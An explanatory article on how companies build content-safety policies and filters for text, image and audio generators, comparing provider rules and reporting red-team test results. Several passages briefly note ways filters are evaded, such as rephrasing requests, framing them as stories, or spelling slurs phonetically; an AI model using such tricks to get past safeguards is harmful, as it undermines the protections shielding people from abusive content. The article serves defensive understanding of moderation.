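# Content-safety policies for AI models that generate text, images and audio

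## How text, image and audio models produce content and where it can be checked

A content-safety policy is a company's set of rules for what its generative AI model may not produce, along with the instructions that put those rules into effect. These policies typically cover sexual material involving children, realistic nude pictures of people who did not agree to them, instructions for building weapons, and imitations of a real person's voice. Models now produce content in several forms, or modalities, including text, images and audio (video mostly raises the same problems as still images). The same harm often needs a different rule in each modality. For example, a realistic video of a living, named mayor taking a bribe can pass for evidence, while a short story in which a mayor takes one is ordinary fiction.

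Software makes nearly all of these decisions because there are too many for people to handle. OpenAI says its image tools produce more than 3 billion images a week, according to The Next Web. How a model generates its output determines where the software can intervene and what information it can use.

### Words, pictures and voices

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, given the text so far, then picks one and adds it. Most chat products show the words as they arrive, so the provider has to choose when to check them. *SentGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes a filter for streamed text, describes the options. Checking the full response means waiting until the model has finished writing. Checking every token means judging fragments, which makes verdicts unstable and false alarms frequent. The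 paper's filter holds back each sentence briefly and releases it once it passes.

Checking a response before it is complete may, in many cases, work nearly as well as waiting for the end. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), which reads a response token by token as it is generated, performed about as well as detectors that had the whole response, after only the first 18% of the tokens on average. Harmful answers apparently tend to show signs of harm early. But the 18% is an average, and *SentGuard* points to long reasoning outputs, where the evidence of harm builds up gradually.

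Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine the whole canvas over many steps. Others, including the generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in 2025, build the picture in sequence, much as a language model builds a sentence. With either method, the usual check examines the finished image as a whole, because what a picture shows depends on how its parts are combined (a knife beside a cake, a knife at a throat). The provider can still withhold the image before anyone sees it, though this wastes some computation. Images can also be checked while they are being generated. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes step-by-step evaluation during generation, for images and for the video model Sora 2.

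Synthetic speech can be harmful because of its words or its voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) distinguishes three methods. Text-to-speech reads out a script. Voice cloning does the same in a particular person's voice, using a numerical representation of that voice computed from a recording. Voice conversion takes a recording of one speaker and renders the same words in another's voice. It uses no script, so a text filter can't check the words until another program transcribes the audio. A transcript also omits the voice, so checking it would not reveal that a model was imitating someone. Windows Central reported that when OpenAI introduced spoken conversation with GPT-4o, the model sometimes began to imitate the user's voice in noisy surroundings. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and ran a classifier on the output to detect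 departures from them.

Live speech also leaves little time to check an answer before the user hears it. Older voice assistants chained a speech recognizer, a text model and a speech synthesizer, so a filter could examine the written text before it was spoken. OpenAI says GPT-Live-1 instead uses a single model that handles incoming and outgoing audio together and can listen while it talks. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run during the conversation. They can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call, but they cannot undo what the user has already heard.

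An uploaded photo lets a model depict people it could not draw from a written prompt alone. Without one, the model may be able to draw a film star, whose face appears often in its training data, but not the user's colleague. Similarly, a few seconds of recorded speech let a model imitate a person's voice. The instruction and the file then have to be checked together, because "remove the jacket" could mean taking the cover off a book or clothing off a person, depending on the photo. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists this kind of combined analysis, aimed at malicious edits, among the product's safeguards.

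### Usage policy, internal rules and filter

"The policy" can mean three different things. One is the usage policy, the public document that users must follow. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026, and describes itself as only one part of a broader safety system. Such documents are short and general, so they do not settle whether a particular drawing of a wound is too graphic.

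Internal rules are the detailed instructions that a model or human reviewer uses to decide individual cases, and they can differ sharply from what the public would assume. In August 2025, Global News carried a Reuters report on one such document at Meta. The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined acceptable chatbot behavior for staff and contractors. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. It allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children, and Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

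A filter is any automatic check that can stop a request or an output. Often it has no access to the written rules. Instead, people label thousands of examples under those rules, and the filter learns to reproduce the labels; in OpenAI's words, it "never actually sees the safety policy." If the company changes a rule, such a filter keeps enforcing the old one until someone retrains it. Some newer filters are reasoning models that read the written rules each time they check an item, which takes more time and computing.

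When a chatbot refuses to draw a diagram for a breast self-examination, the cause may be a usage policy that forbids all nudity, internal rules that make no exception for medical images, or an error by the filter.

### How a filter decides

Most filters are classifiers, which are models that score how likely a piece of content is to belong to a prohibited category. For graphic violence, a classifier might give a battlefield photo 0.97 and a still from a boxing match 0.60. Someone must also set a threshold, the score above which the system blocks an item or sends it to review. A threshold of 0.9 would stop only the battlefield photo, while 0.5 would stop both images. Thresholds can differ by category. *PGuard* (2026), a filter for models that handle both text and images, computes a probability for every category at every token and compares each with that category's own threshold.

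A high score means that content is likely to be harmful, not that the harm is severe. In an example from Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for developers who build on its Gemini models, "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up," though many people would call the second more severe. A developer who lowers the threshold will therefore also block content that is less likely to be harmful, regardless of its severity.

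The filter's performance is measured by recall, the share of prohibited items it catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are actually prohibited. Google's machine-learning course gives an example with thirty items, eleven of which belong to the class the model should detect. With a high threshold, the model flags eight items, seven of them correctly, for a precision of 7/8 (88%) and a recall of 7/11 (64%). With a low threshold, it flags twelve, nine of them correctly, so recall rises to 9/11 (82%) and precision falls to 9/12 (75%). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the provider needs a better classifier to improve both measures.

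Hash matching does something else: it looks for copies of files that someone has already identified as illegal. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator, works through a simple version. Turn the picture grey, shrink it, cut it into a five-by-five grid, and write 1 or 0 for each square according to whether it is lighter or darker than the average. The resulting 25 digits are the picture's hash, or fingerprint. A resized copy should give nearly the same digits, so the software counts a small enough difference from a hash on the list as a match. (A stricter type, the cryptographic hash, changes completely if a single pixel does, and so finds only exact copies.)

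Hash matching measures how similar two pictures look without identifying what they show. In Ofcom's example, two very different photos of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photos of different hamburgers may. This is a serious limit for generative AI, because a picture that a model has just made is not on any list of known files. Providers therefore need classifiers for new material and use hash matching for known files, mostly in training data and uploads.

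### Five points at which a provider can act

The earliest place to check content is the training data, where providers use hash matching and classifiers to find and remove prohibited material. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the purpose is to keep the model from acquiring the ability to produce sexual material involving children. The video company Runway also excludes sexual content involving adults, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Filtering works best when the prohibited content looks distinctive. It does little to prevent forged letters or fake endorsements, which require only ordinary writing skill, and it doesn't affect what users upload later.

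The model's own behavior is the next check. Developers train models to decline some requests and to answer others with care. In an image product, the refusal may come from a separate model. OpenAI (2025) explained that the chat model in ChatGPT can refuse to start the image generator. The model can use the whole conversation, while a filter may have only one message. It can also give a better response than a refusal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes work with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organization, on how Claude should respond to people who mention self-harm. Google relies on trained behavior enough to leave the adjustable filters off by default in recent Gemini models, though its protections against core harms such as child endangerment always stay on.

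OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts written to produce forbidden images. In the standard mode, 22.0% of the resulting images broke the rules. The figure fell to 6.7% in a mode that reasons first and that OpenAI had trained to turn such requests into safe ones. Users can still sometimes get the model to comply by rephrasing a request or presenting it as part of a story.

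A check on the request runs before generation, so blocking a request at this stage saves the computation needed to produce the output. The check covers the prompt and any uploaded file, which makes it the natural place for hash matching. Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material at this point. The check cannot cover the output, so it can miss a prohibited image generated from an innocent prompt or block an alarming prompt that would have produced nothing prohibited.

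The output check examines what the model made. In OpenAI's test of the standard mode, an automated grader found 685 images in violation. The check on finished images caught 598 of them, and the check on prompts caught 529. Together they caught 658, a recall of 96.1%, because the prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed. Without the prompt check, 87 violating images would have got through instead of 27. The test used hostile prompts, so these figures do not describe ordinary traffic. An output check also examines only the output, so it cannot determine whether the woman in a flattering portrait agreed to the picture.

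The last place to check is the account, where providers can detect abuse that is visible only across many outputs, such as an influence operation that publishes thousands of individually harmless political posts under invented names. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and analyzes the summaries for such patterns, which can lead to warnings or account termination. Action against accounts generally comes after the system has already produced something, and it does not reliably keep people out. OpenAI reports that people it has banned try to return with new accounts. When another company builds an app on a model, the provider may also be unable to tell that app's users apart. Anthropic, for example, lets developers choose whether to pass on user IDs.

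### One birthday message in three forms

Suppose a man asks for a birthday message to his daughter from her great-aunt Ruth.

As text, this is four warm lines with Ruth's name underneath, and a classifier would find nothing to flag. Readers know that anyone can type a name under a message, so the rules need little more than a ban on impersonation for fraud. Only the account's activity might look odd, if the same man requested five hundred such messages, each signed with a different aunt's name and mentioning a bank transfer.

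Now he wants a picture. If the model invents an elderly woman with a cake, the only new problem might be the cake's decoration, since someone owns the rights to a famous cartoon character. If he uploads a photo of Ruth, it shows a real person's face and perhaps children in the background. Ruth may not have agreed to the edit. That may not matter if he adds a party hat, but it would if he put her in a bikini. The provider needs a rule that separates the two edits, and a check that considers the photo and the instruction together. The daughter may also mistake the finished picture for a photograph. OpenAI attaches metadata and an invisible watermark to its images for that reason, but she would have to look for them.

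For the spoken clip he supplies an old voicemail from Ruth. The script is the same four lines, which pass every text filter. In one of OpenAI's preset voices they would be a greeting card read aloud, but in Ruth's voice they become a statement she never made. A listener has good reason to believe she made it. In a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues, reviewed by Sun and colleagues, people judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time. The voicemail doesn't show whether Ruth consented, or whether she is still alive. The clone can also read any other script, including one that asks for money. The provider therefore has to settle consent before it makes the voice, because later checks on the words won't test for it.

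## Drawing up the list of prohibited content

A company writing its first content-safety policy can start from the lists that other companies publish. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a taxonomy by researchers from Virtue AI and several American universities, is based on a line-by-line reading of eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers sorted the material by hand because they feared that language models would invent entries. They arrived at 314 risk categories, which they grouped under 45 headings, then under 16 broader ones, and finally under 4. Company policies were often more specific than regulations. For instance, they included encouraging self-harm, which government documents were often too general to mention.

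Covering more of the 314 categories doesn't make a policy better. The Chinese developer DeepSeek covered the most categories, but it was also the only one of the nine developers that operated in all three jurisdictions. The researchers regard some categories in Chinese companies' policies, such as "damaging state interests," as censorship when regulators enforce them. The taxonomy also doesn't distinguish between text, images and audio. Its top headings are system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks, so a company using it as a template still has to work out where one rule can cover all three media.

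### What the current lists share

The lists now in force come from companies with different products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, like OpenAI's, dates from November 2026; it took effect on the 12th, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes such documents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) binds users of its generative products, while its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* set out what the chatbot should not produce. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, governs the chatbot Grok. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* and Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines* (2026) deal mainly with images, and Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2026) mainly with generated songs.

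All seven companies prohibit fraud or scams, sexual content involving children, and pornographic fakes of real people. Adobe prohibits these fakes through a general ban on pornography and explicit nudity. The companies' policies differ on most other subjects, at least in wording.

| Provider and date | Sexual content with adults | Violence and gore | Likeness of a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Nov. 20, 2026 | No general ban; sexual violence and non-consensual content banned | Use for violence banned; graphic depictions restricted for minors | Consent required where the result could pass for real |
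| Google, Dec. 17, 2024 | Banned if made for pornography or gratification | Gemini should avoid gratuitous gore, real or fictional | Undisclosed impersonation banned if meant to deceive |
| Anthropic, Nov. 12, 2026 | Banned, including erotic chat | Promoting, trivializing or glorifying it banned | Misleading impersonation banned; disclosed parody allowed |
| SpaceXSI, Aug. 14, 2026 | No general ban | No general rule on depictions | Undressing, pornographic likenesses and deceptive impersonation banned |
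| Midjourney, undated | Banned, including nudity | Banned, including blood | Banned if it could harass, defame or harm |
| Adobe, May 15, 2026 | Pornography and explicit nudity banned | Glorifying it banned | Violating privacy or publicity rights banned |
| Suno, Aug. 6, 2026 | Banned if explicit | Graphic violence banned | Voice or likeness banned without permission |

Policies differ most on sexual content with adults. SpaceXSI's policy depends mostly on whether the person shown is real, probably partly because of a scandal. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (January 2026) reported that the company had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, after critics said the tool was victimizing women and children.

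The companies also have different rules on elections. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying even when the content is true, and Midjourney prohibits images made for campaigns. Google and Anthropic prohibit deception about elections, which does not rule out truthful campaign leaflets.

Some prohibitions depend on what the product generates. OpenAI prohibits academic dishonesty and tailored advice that requires a professional license, both of which mainly concern writing. Midjourney defines gore by what a viewer would see, such as severed limbs, blood or a person being shot. Anthropic's list covers weapons in far more detail than SpaceXSI's, including mounting them on drones and making a pathogen more transmissible. Anthropic also prohibits sustained and needless cruelty toward its own models, which seems to be unique among these lists.

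Audio companies also have rules specific to music and voices. Suno prohibits reproducing existing songs and warns on its help page that it may refuse to generate a song with excessive profanity. The *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* of LANDR, which makes tools for musicians, prohibits unauthorized robocalls and attempts to evade voice verification. Typecast's *Usage policy* bars customers from using its synthetic voices for adult chat rooms or escort services. That rule depends on where the recording is used, since the script itself may be inoffensive.

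ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (October 9, 2026) requires government bodies to get written approval before using any of the company's services, including its voice generator. Under the policy, even a failed attempt to break the rules is a violation.

### The short lists behind commercial filters

Companies that sell filters use much shorter lists. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the guide for its cloud customers, lists four categories that a developer can adjust for text: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Developers can't adjust the separate filters for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and sensitive personal information. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service also has four categories for both text and images: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm.

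Microsoft's and Google's sets of four categories overlap less than they appear to. Microsoft puts harassment under hate and fairness, while Google gives it its own category. Google has no separate category for self-harm, so the developer of a counseling app can't set a threshold for that subject alone. Neither set includes fraud, impersonation, election deception or copyright, which take up much of the usage policies, although Google separately checks for text that recites a source. A fake endorsement can use exactly the same words as a real one, so a classifier that scores only the words can't tell them apart.

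The same category can cover different content in text and in images. Microsoft rates text on eight levels of severity, from 0 to 7, and images on four. Its hate scale for text depends on what a passage asserts, and Holocaust denial is at level 5. The image scale relies much more on symbols and how they are treated. A national flag with a cross on it is rated safe, Nazi symbolism is one level higher, and glorified Nazi symbolism is at the top level. The definitions still reflect their origin in text, since Microsoft describes violence as "language related to physical actions" even though the category also covers images.

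Microsoft places an autopsy report at level 4 for violence, so a developer that blocks text at level 4 and above would block the report. That threshold may suit a children's homework app but would be useless to a police academy.

### Four questions to ask about each category

Deciding whether a category needs its own rule in a particular modality is harder than copying the headings from another company's list. Policy writers can decide most cases by asking four questions.

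Content may be prohibited because it is harmful in itself or because someone could use it to do harm. Google's Gemini guidelines use different verbs for the two cases. The model should not "describe or depict" gratuitous violence or explicit sex, and it should not "encourage or enable" dangerous activities. When the content itself is harmful, its form makes a large difference. A realistic picture of a mutilated body can upset anyone who glimpses it, whereas a paragraph in a war novel affects only someone who reads it, so images usually need stricter rules than text. When the danger is in how someone could use the content, the test is whether a person could follow the output. Instructions for making an explosive work as well read aloud as printed. A labeled assembly diagram of a grenade might also teach someone how to make one, but an ordinary picture of a grenade teaches the viewer almost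 nothing.

Whether an output identifies a real person matters most when the output could pass for evidence, such as a video of a mayor taking a bribe. OpenAI's rule on likeness, which includes photorealistic images and voices, applies where the result "could confuse authenticity." Written claims about real people fall mostly under its rules on defamation, harassment and impersonation. If the model invents a face or voice that resembles nobody in particular, the company doesn't need anyone's consent. Google's ban on deceptive impersonation also covers people who have died.

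Whether a rule should consider the user's purpose depends on whether the law prohibits the material itself or what someone does with it. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess CSAM for any purpose, so the rule can't depend on the user's explanation. OpenAI and SpaceXSI both report suspected material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse. With fraud, the crime is deceiving someone. A rule on fraud has to mention purpose because a bank may want a phishing email to train its staff, while a thief may want the same email to rob the bank's customers. In Google's section on misleading activities, four of the five entries end with the words "in order to deceive."

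Whether content is illegal can also depend on its modality, because a statute may apply only to visual depictions or only to sound recordings. The law also limits the exceptions a policy can make. Google says it may make exceptions to its policy for education, documentary, science and art. That wording covers the entire list of prohibited content, but it can hardly apply to images that are illegal to possess.

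One consideration in drawing up the list is whether software can recognize the content. Software can detect nudity in a picture fairly directly, but not whether the person shown consented. Companies often block something related that software can detect instead. Suno may refuse to generate a song that includes the name of a well-known artist, and ElevenLabs' *Safety* page describes blocks on cloning celebrity and other high-risk voices. Such substitutes can block acceptable content and miss harmful content. A block on names may stop a fan's tribute that mentions a singer, and it does little to protect a wedding singer who isn't on the list of blocked names.

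A rule can be worth writing even when no filter can enforce it, because it gives the company grounds to act on complaints. Users also shouldn't assume that the filter matches the rules exactly. Midjourney warns that an input may break its rules even if the system lets it through, and Anthropic says that being blocked doesn't by itself mean a user has violated its policy.

### The categories in each modality

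Applied to the usual categories, the questions lead to roughly the following defaults. Individual companies depart from them, most of all on sexual content.

| Category | Text | Image and video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Banned, including fiction and roleplay | Banned, whether edited or wholly generated | Banned, whether spoken or sung |
| Sexual content, invented adults | Limited: romance allowed, providers split on erotica | Usually banned; artistic or medical nudity sometimes allowed | Usually banned |
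| Sexual content about a real person | Usually banned, often as harassment | Banned without consent; many providers ban it outright | Banned without consent; a voice alone can identify someone |
| Other portrayals of a real person | Allowed: biography, criticism, open satire | Limited: consent needed if it could pass for real | Limited: consent needed to copy the voice |
| Violence and gore | Allowed in news and fiction; limited if gratuitous | Limited; some image services ban any blood | Limited on much the same terms as text |
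| Hate and harassment | Attacks banned; quotation and history allowed | Attacks banned; hate symbols limited by context | Attacks banned, including in song lyrics |
| Self-harm | Methods and encouragement banned; support allowed | Promotion and graphic scenes banned | Methods and encouragement banned; support allowed |
| Making weapons | Usable instructions banned; general explanation allowed | Ordinary pictures allowed; usable diagrams banned | Usable instructions banned |
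| Fraud and impersonation | Banned when meant to deceive | Forged documents and false evidence banned | Deceptive voice clones and scam calls banned |
| Elections | Deception banned; campaigning limited by some | Deception banned; campaigning limited by some | Deception banned; campaigning limited by some |
| Copyrighted work | Limited: long copied passages | Limited: protected characters and artwork | Copies of existing songs banned |

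Two rows barely change from left to right. Companies want to prevent users from obtaining sexual content involving minors in any form. Anthropic, for instance, extends its ban to fictional settings and counts anyone under 18 as a minor, whatever the local law. For elections, the companies are concerned with how a message affects voters. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* expressly applies its limits on mass campaign messaging to written, audio and visual material.

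The rules for text, images and audio differ most for ordinary portrayals of real people. Most providers would allow a written sketch in which a living film star loses an argument with a waiter. They would usually require the star's consent for a realistic video of the scene or a recording in the star's voice, but not for a recording in a preset narrator's voice.

The table also omits some overlap between columns. An image generator that can draw legible text can produce an image of a written bomb recipe, which is as usable as the same recipe in a chat window. The text rule should therefore also apply to words in images. Likewise, a video with speech needs the image rules for what it shows and the audio rules for its soundtrack.

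### One policy for every product, or several

OpenAI has moved back and forth on this choice. In February 2023 it combined its rules on use cases and on content into one document. In January 2024 it added more guidance for specific services, and on October 29, 2025 it adopted a universal set of policies for all its products. According to Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), the company replaced its separate sections on prohibited uses and prohibited business cases with standards that apply to every user.

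The best argument for a single policy covering all modalities is that products now combine them. Someone who makes a short video may use one model to write the script, another to draw the scenes and a third to speak the lines. With three separate policies, the companies' lawyers would have to keep three definitions of harassment consistent, and a user might find the most permissive one. ElevenLabs, best known for synthetic voices, now applies one policy to audio, text, images, video and music.

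A single document is also easier to revise. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) announced clearer protections for teenagers and clearer limits on training competing models, and the changes applied to all of the company's services at once.

A universal policy has to use vague terms such as "graphic" or "gratuitous," and someone then has to decide what those mean for a drawing, a poem or a sound recording. Separate rules can be more specific. Midjourney can tell users to avoid blood and people in showers because it generates images, but the same words in a chatbot's policy would rule out most crime novels. Separate rules can also deal with risks that exist in only one modality, as LANDR's ban on robocalls does.

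OpenAI's documents suggest that a universal policy isn't enough on its own. The company's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, have separate provisions for particular features. Customers who use Prompt-to-Voice, which creates a synthetic voice from a written description, must disclose that the speech is AI-generated even if the voice belongs to no one. They also need express consent to reproduce a real person's voice.

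The rule for images is stricter than the universal usage policy. The usage policy requires consent for a likeness that could confuse people about its authenticity. The service terms bar users of the features that accept images and videos from reproducing anyone's likeness without express consent. If a user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for a cartoon with enormous ears, the usage policy seems to permit it because nobody would mistake the cartoon for a photograph, but the service terms appear to forbid it unless the colleague agrees.

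A reasonable compromise is to keep one list of prohibitions and write separate definitions and examples for each modality, as Microsoft does with its severity scales. Some rules may need to cover a single feature rather than a whole modality. Midjourney, for example, has extra rules for its Editor, which alters existing images, and promises especially strict action against anyone who uses it to sexualize a real person. A company may need a separate rule like this for any feature that accepts a real person's face or voice.

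## Building the filters for text, images and sound

Once a company has its list of prohibited content, it needs software that applies the list to every request. OpenAI's description of the filters around ChatGPT's image generator is a useful first example because it explains each step and includes test results. The description and figures here are for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card for version 2.6, which came out in November.

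### Three checks around an image generator

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague and types, "Turn this into a police mug shot."

In the first check, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's rules and refuses it if it finds a violation, before the request reaches the image generator. The words alone of a request for a man's mug shot give little reason to refuse, since a mug shot of an invented man would be harmless.

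The second check covers everything that goes into the generator, including uploaded photos. OpenAI runs this check with a separate model, which it calls a monitor and has trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt and the company's content policies. Because the monitor receives both the photo and the instruction, it can infer that the result would show a real person under arrest.

The same monitor then checks the finished picture before the user sees it, which can catch problematic content the user didn't request. For example, a request for a Berlin street in 1936 may produce an image with swastika flags, and the monitor has to determine whether they belong in a historical scene. The monitor also applies a separate set of rules on biological risks to every input and output.

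Any one of the three checks can stop a picture, which makes it harder for a prohibited image to get through, but each check also adds its own mistakes. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the system had blocked a picture of two women in leotards hosting a goth aerobics show, even with moderation set to low. The error message listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual," so the prompt had passed and a later check stopped the finished picture. The user said ChatGPT always produced the image. This is only one complaint, and the blocked picture may have been more revealing than the prompt.

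OpenAI seems to have changed the first check since the previous version. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card described text classifiers for this step, while the newer card describes a language model. A language model can follow a rule with exceptions, such as one that allows nudity in medical diagrams. The extra time it takes matters little because users are already waiting for the picture. Even the faster model in version 2.6 needs about six seconds at low quality, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

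### What happened to hostile prompts

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it wrote to provoke prohibited images. Each prompt could end in one of three ways: the generator made a safe picture anyway, the filters blocked the request or the picture, or the user would have seen an unsafe image. The table gives the results for Sunburst, one of the two models in version 2.5. For Flare, the other model, the overall rate of unsafe images shown was 1.41%.

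| Category of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
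| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

The fall from 1.64% to 1.09% could be due to chance. OpenAI compared the two versions with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which they had different outcomes, and found no statistically significant difference in unsafe images shown, either overall or within a category. The percentages are based on small counts. For example, the figures for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193, in which case the drop from 2.07% to 0.52% would be a drop from four images to one. There is better evidence that the newer model more often makes a safe picture in the first place (77.0% of the time, up from 75.2%).

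Filters stopped most of the sexual prompts, while most of the hate prompts produced safe pictures. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it probably comes from what each kind of prompt requires the picture to show.

A picture can fulfill a request for explicit sex only by showing it. Hatred often lies in a caption or in the user's reason for asking. If a user asks the generator to mock an ethnic group, it can draw ordinary people in ordinary clothes, and the result counts as safe. Nudity is also fairly easy for software to detect, so OpenAI can block it aggressively. The "blocked" column counts every prompt that the filters stopped, so it may include sexual prompts that would never have produced an explicit picture.

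The filters did worst on wrongdoing. They caught about 78% of the unsafe images in that category, compared with more than 99% for sexual prompts, assuming every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced an unsafe image. A picture that helps someone commit a crime, such as a forged receipt, may look entirely ordinary.

These rates can't be used to estimate how many of the 4 billion images people now make each week with OpenAI's tools are unsafe. Most people ask for things like logos and birthday cards, and the test doesn't measure how often anyone tries to get around the rules. The rate also depends on the prompts and the grading. Version 2.0 let through roughly 0.9% in OpenAI's earlier test of its standard mode and 1.64% in this one. The test also can't measure overblocking (refusing or removing content that the policy allows), because it contained no harmless prompts.

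### Three ways to check sound

Some widely available filters don't accept audio. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to a free service that scores text and images for harmful content, says that the model doesn't classify audio. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) also lists audio as out of scope for Nvidia's filter. A company with a voice product can still use such filters, but only on the written text of what is said.

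The simplest way to filter generated speech is to check the script. In text-to-speech, a text filter can read the whole script and stop the job before the model generates any audio. This takes little compute and covers every category that the text filter covers. But it can miss harmful audio. A user can spell a slur phonetically, so that the filter doesn't recognize it but the synthesizer still pronounces it correctly. Delivery can also change the meaning of a line. For example, "We know where you live" is reasonable in an advertisement for a delivery service but becomes a threat when whispered. Voice conversion and live conversation have no script to check.

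Another method is to transcribe the output and run the text filter on the transcript. This can catch the phonetic slur, because a speech recognizer usually transcribes a spoken word with its ordinary spelling. It also works on uploaded recordings. But the recognizer's mistakes carry over to the filter, and they are more likely with unfamiliar accents, invented slang, or lyrics sung over drums.

Even a perfect transcript leaves out a good deal:

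- Tone. "Go on, then, do it" can be encouragement to a nervous diver or cruelty to someone who has just mentioned suicide.
- Identity, since the transcript of a cloned voice looks like any other.
- Sounds other than speech, such as gunshots, screams or moaning. A sexual recording without words produces an empty transcript, which passes every text filter.

The remaining method is to classify the audio itself. Such a classifier often works from a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment, and scores short stretches of sound. It can detect screaming or a resemblance to a particular voice. OpenAI added a narrow classifier of this kind to GPT-4o to detect departures from the preset voices. A broad classifier is harder to build because it needs labeled recordings for each category, in many languages and recording conditions. Short stretches of sound also convey little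 of the meaning, so a classifier that hears two seconds of calm speech can't tell that the speaker is explaining how to build a bomb.

The methods have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. A provider could check the script, if there is one, and a transcript of the audio, then use audio classifiers only for what the transcript omits. For an audiobook or a song, it can do all of this before releasing the file.

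In live conversation, the provider can't hold speech back for long while a filter checks it. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, people hear two or three words a second, so a half-second delay gives the filter about one extra word of context. That is often too little, since a sentence that begins "The best way to kill" may end with "weeds." A two-second delay would supply about five words but make the conversation awkward. The provider can gain some time if the model generates speech faster than it is played.

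Filters designed for written text may not suit voice assistants. When a developer streams a response, OpenAI's service returns its scores only after the full output is available. A chat product could hide the text until then, but a voice assistant that waited would leave the user in silence.

### Fixed categories or a written policy

OpenAI's moderation service is a fixed-category filter that scores each item from 0 to 1 in thirteen categories OpenAI has chosen. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, with every other score close to zero. The developer decides how to use the scores.

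Only six of the thirteen categories cover images: two for violence, three for self-harm and one for sexual content. The other seven, including hate, harassment and advice on committing crimes, work only on text. If a developer sends a picture without text, the service returns a score of 0 for all seven without checking the picture for them, so a racist poster would score 0 for hate. Sexual content involving minors is also a text-only category, though OpenAI released a separate image classifier for it in November 2026.

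Fixed categories are convenient when they match the company's own rules. Otherwise, the company can adjust thresholds but can't change what the scores measure. For example, a bank that wants to stop its chatbot from recommending particular shares won't find a category for that. Thresholds can also go out of date, and OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate them as it upgrades the underlying model.

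The alternative is a filter that takes the rules as input along with the item. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes an image filter that takes a picture and a policy written by the user. The Nvidia filter of Singh and colleagues, published in August 2026, can take a user's message with one image, the assistant's reply and a written policy. If the developer supplies no policy or categories, it uses a default list of 24 categories. It can immediately classify the content as safe or unsafe, or first write a short explanation of how the policy applies.

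Singh and colleagues compared it with other filters by F1, a single score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter with 90% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of about 0.85. On prompts that combine text and images, the Nvidia filter averaged an F1 of 0.81, against 0.68 for the best alternative, the general-purpose model that Nvidia had started from. On text alone, it came second to Qwen3Guard, a text-only filter. It scored 0.85 on prompts and 0.83 on replies, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.89 and 0.86. On custom policies, it scored 0.85, and the best competitor, Granite Guardian 3.3, scored 0.83.

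A company that handles only text in standard categories would thus do slightly better with the specialist model. The results are less useful to a company with unusual rules, because the custom-policy comparison didn't include a classifier trained on thousands of examples labeled under the policy being tested. Such a classifier might well perform best, though the company would have to build it and keep retraining it.

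Written reasoning didn't reliably improve the filter's verdicts. With reasoning switched on, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.83 under a policy for a game but fell from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for film. Reasoning is mainly useful because it shows a human reviewer which rule the model cited, but it also slows the filter down. With reasoning off, the filter processed an image and its text in 76 milliseconds, compared with 118 for Meta's Llama Guard 4, in a test that sent one request at a time.

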